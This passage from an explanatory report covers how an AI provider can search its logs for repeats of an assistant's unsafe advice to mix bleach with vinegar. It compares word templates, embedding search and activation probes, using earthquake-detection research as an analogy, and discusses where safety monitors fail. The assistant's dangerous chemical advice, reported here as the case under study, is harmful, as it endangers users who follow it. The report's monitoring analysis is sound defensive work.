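Ralev and colleagues recommend collecting candidates by cosine similarity and checking them with a separate program. Their checker uses a grid of similarities between each token of one text and each token of the other. The match count uses a simpler grid, with a 1 where two words are the same and a 0 elsewhere. Its score at each lag is the sum along one diagonal. With embeddings, a pair such as "make" and "get" can add a value between 0 and 1 to that sum.

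The checker's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the scores in the grid. A common method adds up the scores of each token's best match, wherever that match occurs. This method was good at finding relevant passages but gave sentences with a reversed meaning almost the same scores as true matches. A small neural network trained on the whole grid was much better at telling reversed meanings from true matches.

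For one incident, the provider may prefer to have people or a large language model read the candidates and decide whether each one says the mixture is safe. A model used for this needs its own test. Frias tried a model specialised for spotting contradictions, and it did hardly better than chance on new examples.

### Linear probes as learned templates

A template made from one output can only find passages that resemble that output. A linear probe uses a template learned from many labelled examples. It also works on different numbers. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of intermediate values called activations, and the probe scores them with

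z = w·x + b.

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights and b is a fixed offset. The inner product w·x is calculated the same way as a template's score at one lag, so w acts as a template for a pattern in the model's activations.

The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average activations for harmless examples from the average for harmful ones. Multiplying that difference by R⁻¹, where R is now the covariance of the activations, corrects for ordinary variation and gives weights of the same form as the matched filter's. Most probes instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights whose scores best predict the labels.

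Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built to detect content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines activations from every layer of the model, because using fewer layers made it less accurate. The score at a single token can jump for no good reason, so during training the researchers averaged it over 16 tokens:

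average score at token t = (1/16) Σ z[t − j], summed over j = 0, …, 15.

In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, since this requires storing only one number. The average rises far only when a passage looks harmful for several tokens in a row.

Each training label applied to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation can begin with harmless text. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. This let the probe give a harmful conversation's harmless opening a low score without a penalty, but penalized it heavily for even one confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

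A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 46-layer model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05 per cent, which is fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe had passed on. This is acceptable for a first filter, but sending everything the probe flagged to human reviewers would overwhelm them. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

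Probes are less convenient for an old log, because it normally contains text and not activations. Storing activations for a model of that size would take about 75 terabytes for a log of 200 million tokens, at two bytes per value. The provider can instead run the logged conversations through the model again, but this takes far more compute than the probe itself and requires a copy of the model.

### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

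A probe for harm may respond to alarming language instead of harm. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* by training probes on four models with 450 prompts, in which safe and unsafe requests used the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it concerns a computer program.

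On prompts of this type that were not in their training data, the probes scored an unsafe prompt higher than a safe one in 88 to 93 per cent of random pairs. A classifier that used only the text reached 73 per cent, so the probes detected more than vocabulary. On prompts from another source, however, the figures were 67 to 84 per cent for the probes and 64 per cent for the text classifier.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts from the new source and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. If a log contained 5,000 such passages, a probe with the same error rates would flag 1,450 to 2,100 of them. Warnings like sentence D could easily be among them, although Tsatsos tested users' requests and not a model's answers.

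Thresholds did not carry over either. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the new one. The weights carried over better. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two later models built from the same base model, and it separated safe from unsafe prompts about as well as before. A provider that measured the error rates again could therefore keep a probe after some updates.

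Negation can be difficult for a linear score for a mathematical reason. Adding "not" makes "it is safe to mix them" harmless, but it makes "it is dangerous to mix them" harmful. No fixed number of points for "not" can produce both effects, unless the model's activations already represent the combined meaning. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear score with products of activations, such as

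z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ vᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The products let the effect of one value depend on another. For some models and categories of harmful prompt, the extended probes were up to 10 per cent more accurate than linear ones. The program can keep average computation low by calculating the extra terms only when the linear score is uncertain.

### Choosing between fixed and learned templates

| | Word template | Embedding of one sentence | Linear probe |
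|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | One | One | Hundreds or thousands, with labels |
| Other requirements | None | An embedding model | The model's activations |
| How to check a score | Count the matching words | Run the embedding model again | Run the language model again |
| What it finds best | Near copies | Reworded versions of the claim | Other cases of the same kind |
| Typical false alarms | Warnings with nearly the same words | Harmless answers on the same subject | Harmless text that sounds dangerous |

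On the day of the complaint, the provider has one example of the bleach sentence, so it can only use a fixed template. Tsatsos's 450 prompts are at the low end of what a probe needs, while Oldfield and colleagues used a dataset with 86,800 training examples. But Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their examples and found that adding more didn't help.

The outputs a probe can detect depend on its training examples. A probe trained on false claims about many household chemicals might flag an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, even though the bleach-and-vinegar template would rank that answer low. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related content would probably miss both the ammonia answer and the vinegar answer, because it was trained on a different kind of harm.

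A provider can start with a fixed template and use the results to build a learned one. Reviewers will label each candidate from the word and embedding searches as a repeat, a warning or something unrelated. The labeled candidates are useful training data because they include warnings like sentence D, which are the most important cases to train a probe not to flag. They contain few of the repeats that both searches missed, so the provider should add reworded versions of the claim before training.

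## What a search for known cases leaves out

Word templates, embedding searches and reviewers' labels all start from an output that someone has already found, so they are unlikely to find a failure unlike any on the provider's list. Seismologists know this limit well from about 20 years of searching continuous recordings of ground motion for repeats of known earthquakes.

### Ten years of earthquakes in southern California

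In *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California*, Ross, Trugman and colleagues (2019) used recordings of about 284,000 known earthquakes as templates for a matched-filter search of ten years of continuous data. The search ran on 200 graphics processors and increased the catalogue for those years from about 180,000 earthquakes to 1.81 million, or roughly six new ones per template. With these additions, for example, a 2012 swarm near Brawley appears to have started nearly ten hours earlier than the old catalogue suggested.

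Each template generally matched only earthquakes within 100 to 200 metres of its own source, so the search would miss earthquakes in places that had no template. The researchers think the number of small earthquakes they missed this way is probably "negligible", because their starting catalogue covered 17 years and included every earthquake above magnitude 1.7.

This argument is reasonable for busy places. Earthquakes become about ten times more frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a spot that produces 100 earthquakes above magnitude 0 should produce about two above magnitude 1.7, and either could serve as a template. A spot that produces only ten will often have none that large. The argument depends on such quiet spots adding little to the total.

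A provider with one complaint can't make the same argument. The seismic stations in California record ground motion whether or not anyone feels an earthquake, but the provider knows about the bleach sentence only because a user complained. Users who believed other false advice and came to no harm had no reason to complain.

In *Generalized Seismic Phase Detection with Deep Learning*, Ross, Meier and colleagues (2018) point out that a search with templates will also miss very large earthquakes and earthquakes in previously quiet regions, because no earlier recording resembles them. They trained a neural network on small and moderate earthquakes in California, and it detected the first waves of the magnitude 7.0 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan at every station within 100 kilometres. Searching a log for known cases would similarly miss a severe failure of a kind that the assistant had never produced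 before.

### A test with planted earthquakes

Perol, Gharbi and Denolle (2017) tested this limit in *Convolutional Neural Network for Earthquake Detection and Location*. They inserted copies of recordings of two real Oklahoma earthquakes, T1 and T2, at random times in day-long stretches of artificial noise. They gave the matched filter only T1 as a template and trained the neural network only on records containing T1.

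The matched filter and the neural network both found every planted copy of T1, even when the signal was slightly weaker than the noise. The matched filter missed almost every copy of T2, even when the signal had about six times the power of the noise. The neural network found most copies of T2, and found all of them when the signal had more than about five times the power of the noise.

The test used only two earthquakes and simple Gaussian noise, and adding T2 as a second template would have solved the matched filter's problem. The test is better evidence of what one template misses than of how the two methods compare in practice. It also shows that a clearer signal doesn't help if the template has the wrong shape. Similarly, sentence E is perfectly legible in the log, but the bleach template matches it at only one position.

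Checking a neural network's new detections can bring back the same limit. Perol and colleagues ran their network on a month of real recordings and got 4,225 detections missing from the official earthquake catalogue. They confirmed 3,949 by finding other detections with similar recordings. The other 276 may be false alarms, but a real earthquake that happened only once would also have failed this check.

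### Known sources and new ones

Later work found that each method detects events the other misses. In *Deep learning detects uncataloged low-frequency earthquakes across regions* (2023), Münchmeyer, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues compared the two on low-frequency earthquakes, faint events that often accompany slow movement on a fault. They found that existing template catalogues for southern Vancouver Island and for Guerrero in Mexico contained many more events than the neural network detected. Templates were more sensitive to the sources they covered.

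About 40 per cent of the neural network's detections on Vancouver Island and 30 per cent in Guerrero were missing from the template catalogues. Nearly all of these matched the known templates no better than noise did, so lowering the threshold would have added noise about as readily as real events. To test the new detections, the researchers randomly shifted the arrival times at each station. The shifted data produced only 5 to 10 per cent as many events as the original data, so chance could not explain most of the new detections.

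More recent comparisons agree. Yoon and Shelly (2024) studied two earthquake sequences in northern California. Deep learning detected more background earthquakes between magnitudes 0 and 2, while template matching detected the smallest ones, below magnitude 0, close to known events. In the workshop slides *Building a High-Resolution Earthquake Catalog from Raw Waveforms*, Beaucé, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe template matching as more sensitive to earthquakes that resemble a template, and suggest using both methods.

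In a log search, a harm classifier or a learned probe could serve as the neural network and find failures that have no template. The template can also find copies of a sentence that the classifier labeled safe.

### The argument from no matches

Suppose that the provider searches its log and finds no further copies of the bleach sentence. It might tell a regulator that the failure did not recur. That conclusion depends on four premises:

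1. The log is complete.
2. The template represents the failure.
3. The threshold is low enough to flag each recurrence.
4. The failure repeats its wording.

Which premise is most likely to fail depends on what the provider means by a recurrence.

| What counts as a recurrence | Weakest premise | What an empty result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The same words | The log is complete | The searched log holds no exact copy |
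| Nearly the same words | The threshold is low enough | The log holds no copy within the search's limit |
| The same content | The failure repeats its wording | Very little about paraphrases |
| The same kind of failure | The template represents the failure | Almost nothing about other dangerous advice |

Exact copies match the template by definition, so a threshold of 12 flags every one in the log if the program has cleaned the text properly. The search can still miss copies if the log has gaps, for instance because the provider deleted old conversations or a business customer keeps its own records.

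The threshold is the main problem for near copies. A matched filter with a threshold of 8 misses sentence C, which has one extra word. The provider could instead use edit distance and report that no passage came within three edits of the template. That statement would be exact, but it would not rule out a copy with four edits.

If the provider treats any output with the same content as the same failure, the assumption that the failure repeats its wording is false for sentence E. Searching by embeddings depends less on that assumption but more on the threshold, because no fixed similarity score separates paraphrases from other text about bleach.

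In the widest sense of recurrence, any dangerous claim about household chemicals counts as a repeat. A template made from one sentence about vinegar can't represent all of those claims, so even a perfect search for its meaning could miss advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

### How much an empty result rules out

An empty result can still be useful evidence if the provider knows the detection rate. If the search finds each recurrence with probability d, and recurrences are independent, the probability that it finds none of n recurrences is

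(1 − d)ⁿ.

At a detection rate of 90 per cent, a search would miss both of two recurrences only 1 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, it would miss all of five recurrences about 3 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it would still miss all of 28 recurrences about 5 per cent of the time.

Gaps in the log weaken the evidence further. If the log contains only a share c of the assistant's outputs, and the missing ones are no more likely to be recurrences than the rest, the formula becomes (1 − cd)ⁿ. A search that finds 90 per cent of the recurrences in a log that is 60 per cent complete finds only 54 per cent of all recurrences. Planted copies can't reveal this loss, because they are all in the log.

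The assumption that the search finds or misses each repeat independently is also doubtful. If 50 users asked the same question and got the same rewording, the search would find all 50 or none. In Guerrero, the template catalogue included nearly all of some bursts of low-frequency earthquakes and none of others. When repeats come in groups like this, many may be no easier to detect than one.

Münchmeyer, Frank and colleagues (2025) show how to report an empty result carefully. *A systematic search for tectonic tremor and low-frequency earthquakes* covers three and a half years of recordings from northern Chile and reports no convincing examples of either. The team then ran the same procedure on recordings from Canada and Japan that contained known events, and it detected them. They also compared noise levels and station spacing, and estimated the weakest event they could have detected in Chile.

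Even then, they did not conclude that the region has no such events. They gave four possible explanations, and each has a counterpart in a log search:

- The events are too weak to detect. In a log, the recurrences may score below the threshold.
- The events happen, but none did during the study. The assistant may have repeated the advice before the log begins or after it ends.
- The region has no such events. The assistant may never have repeated the advice.
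- The events look different there. The assistant may have used other words.

A provider could write its report in the same way, for example: "We searched all answers stored between March and November and found no passage within three edits of the sentence. The same search found 196 of 200 planted copies with up to three edits. It was not designed to find paraphrases." A regulator could learn much more from this than from a statement that the failure did not recur.

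### When the number of matches is a lower bound

If the search finds matches, the provider will want to say how often the failure happened. The number of matches is a lower bound only if reviewers have confirmed each one under the chosen definition and counted it once. If they confirm 42 matches and five of them duplicate records already counted, the assistant repeated the advice at least 37 times. The true number may be much higher, because the search may have missed some.

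An unreviewed count can be higher or lower than the true number of recurrences. Suppose a search flags 500 outputs, of which 420 are warnings like sentence D and 80 are recurrences, and it misses another 120 recurrences. The true number is 200, so the unreviewed count is two and a half times too high. If instead 450 of the 500 were recurrences and the search had missed another 1,500, the unreviewed count would be about a quarter of the true number.

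The search in Chile is an extreme case of overcounting. A neural network flagged 18,640 possible low-frequency earthquakes. The researchers used these as templates, grouped the matches into families and inspected 581 families by hand. None had all the features of a low-frequency earthquake. Many of the signals came from mines, and others from distant earthquakes, including aftershocks near the South Sandwich Islands in the South Atlantic.

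*Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (2026), a study of small earthquakes off Kamchatka in Russia, found two sources of false detections: random noise and strong signals from outside the area. The equivalents in a log are chance matches and harmless answers that use the same stock phrases as the known unsafe output.

Counts can also change greatly with the search settings. In a conference abstract, *Detecting millions of earthquakes in southern California with template matching*, Ross, Hauksson and colleagues (2018) reported about 2.4 million earthquakes for the same ten years. The published catalogue has 1.81 million, or about half that with the stricter threshold mentioned earlier. All three numbers are far above the original 180,000, so the main finding doesn't depend on the settings. The settings matter more when a provider reports an exact number of recurrences to a regulator.

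When a search uses several templates, one event can match more than one of them and be counted more than once. The California search required at least two seconds between detections to reduce this double counting. In a log, the program can merge overlapping matches. The provider should also decide whether it is counting sentences, answers or users, since one user may have received the same advice three times.

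### Adding templates

A provider can find more recurrences by searching with a bank of templates, which could include reworded versions of the unsafe sentence. If sentence E is in the bank, the search can also find "For a tougher cleaning solution, mix vinegar with bleach; there is no danger", which matches E at 12 of 13 positions.

A language model can write 1,000 rewordings in minutes, but the assistant may never use most of them. Dangerous answers that the assistant actually gives, collected in the same way as those for the planted-copy test, are a better source. They also help to estimate what the bank still lacks. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be of a new type:

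chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations.

Suppose the provider collects 200 dangerous answers and groups near copies together. If 24 of the groups have only one member, about 24/200, or 12 per cent, of further dangerous answers will have wording that the bank doesn't cover. The estimate applies only to similar questions put to the same version of the assistant. If the share is high, the provider can collect more answers or rely more on searching by meaning.

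Another way to enlarge the bank is to add outputs that a classifier has flagged and reviewers have confirmed. Seismologists have used an equivalent method successfully. During an earthquake crisis near the Greek island of Santorini, standard processing listed 3,733 earthquakes between 1 February and 3 March 2025, and a neural network found 40,224. *Enhanced Seismicity Monitoring in the Rapid Scientific Response* (Segou, Dervisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the network's detections as templates roughly doubled the catalogue, to about 80,000. *Comparing and integrating artificial intelligence and similarity search* found that the same combination worked best in a test of several methods in southern Italy.

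The provider's classifier might find one answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Once a reviewer confirms that the answer is unsafe, a template made from it could find near copies that the classifier missed. The bank would still have no template for any kind of failure that neither the classifier nor a user had noticed.

Reviewers need to check each output before it becomes a template. If the provider automatically added every match to the bank, sentence D would soon become a template, and the next search would return more correct warnings. *Changes in seismicity in a volcanically active region of the Izu Peninsula* (2024), a study of low-frequency earthquakes in Japan, had a similar problem. Some of its templates resembled distant earthquakes, so the researchers removed those templates and everything found with them. They could do this because they knew which template had produced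 each detection, and a provider should record this too.

### What a larger bank costs

The computing time for a simple search grows in proportion to the number of templates. Chatzakis, Flores-Allende and colleagues (2026) explain in *TREMOR* that seismologists often use fewer templates, fewer stations or less detailed recordings to limit computing time, and rarely repeat a search when the catalogue changes. The paper's software uses the fastest of several exact methods for each template. On four powerful computers, it searched 166.5 billion data points from Chile with 11,922 templates in 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for a version of the standard method. Each template covered only its own channel, and the full collection has 1.3 million templates.

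Searching text usually takes less computation. With a word index, 1,000 templates with words as rare as those in the bleach sentence would need only about 26 million comparisons in a log of 200 million words, which a laptop could do in seconds. The index helps less if the provider lowers the threshold a lot, because the search then has to check more of the log. TREMOR's index has the same weakness, and the software switches to other methods when the threshold is loose.

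Reviewers' time is the more important limit for a provider, because false alarms also grow with the number of templates. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 would remove most of the chance alarms, but it would also cut detection of heavily edited copies of each template from 84 to 67 per cent. A larger bank of templates therefore covers more wordings but may miss more edited copies of each one.

A provider can avoid some of this loss by setting a separate threshold for each template. It could keep a low threshold for the original bleach sentence and use a higher one for a reworded version that matches many harmless cleaning tips. It can also drop a template if the others already match everything it matches.

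### Where the comparison with earthquakes fails

Two earthquakes on the same patch of fault send waves through the same rock to the same instrument, so their recordings look alike. *Global Prevalence of Anti-similar Earthquakes at Intermediate Depth* (2026) describes many pairs of earthquakes whose recordings have correlations above 0.8. Each pair came from almost the same place and probably involved the same kind of movement. Sentences aren't tied to their causes in this way. The same error about bleach can produce sentence A or sentence E, depending on which tokens the program samples, and the exact words of sentence A can also appear in a correction.

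Seismologists can therefore say roughly how far a template reaches, such as 100 to 200 metres in southern California. Nobody has published a similar figure for AI outputs, and it would probably differ between questions, because open-ended advice may vary much more than answers in a fixed format.

Opposites are also harder to tell apart in text than in earthquake recordings. In the 2026 study, some earthquakes had recordings that were upside-down copies of each other, with correlations below −0.8. These earthquakes came from nearly the same place, but the faults moved in opposite directions. The sign of the score is enough to separate such an earthquake from a true repeat. Turning the bleach sentence into its opposite only lowers its score from 12 to 11.

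A provider shouldn't expect growth like the tenfold increase in the California catalogue. According to Understanding AI's *How AI is shaking up the study of earthquakes*, almost all of the 1.6 million new earthquakes were of magnitude 1 or below. Ordinary methods had missed many of them because of noise, and a matched filter is best at recovering faint signals from noise. Sentences in a log aren't obscured this way, so an ordinary text search finds exact copies of the bleach sentence just as well. Recurrences are hard to find when they are worded differently.

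Finally, an assistant can change in a day if the provider updates the model or its instructions, and the new version may give the same bad advice in words that none of the old templates match. After each update, the provider would need to ask the original question again and add any new dangerous wordings to the bank. Earthquake templates can last much longer because rock changes slowly, so a recording from 2000 could still serve as a template for earthquakes in 2017.
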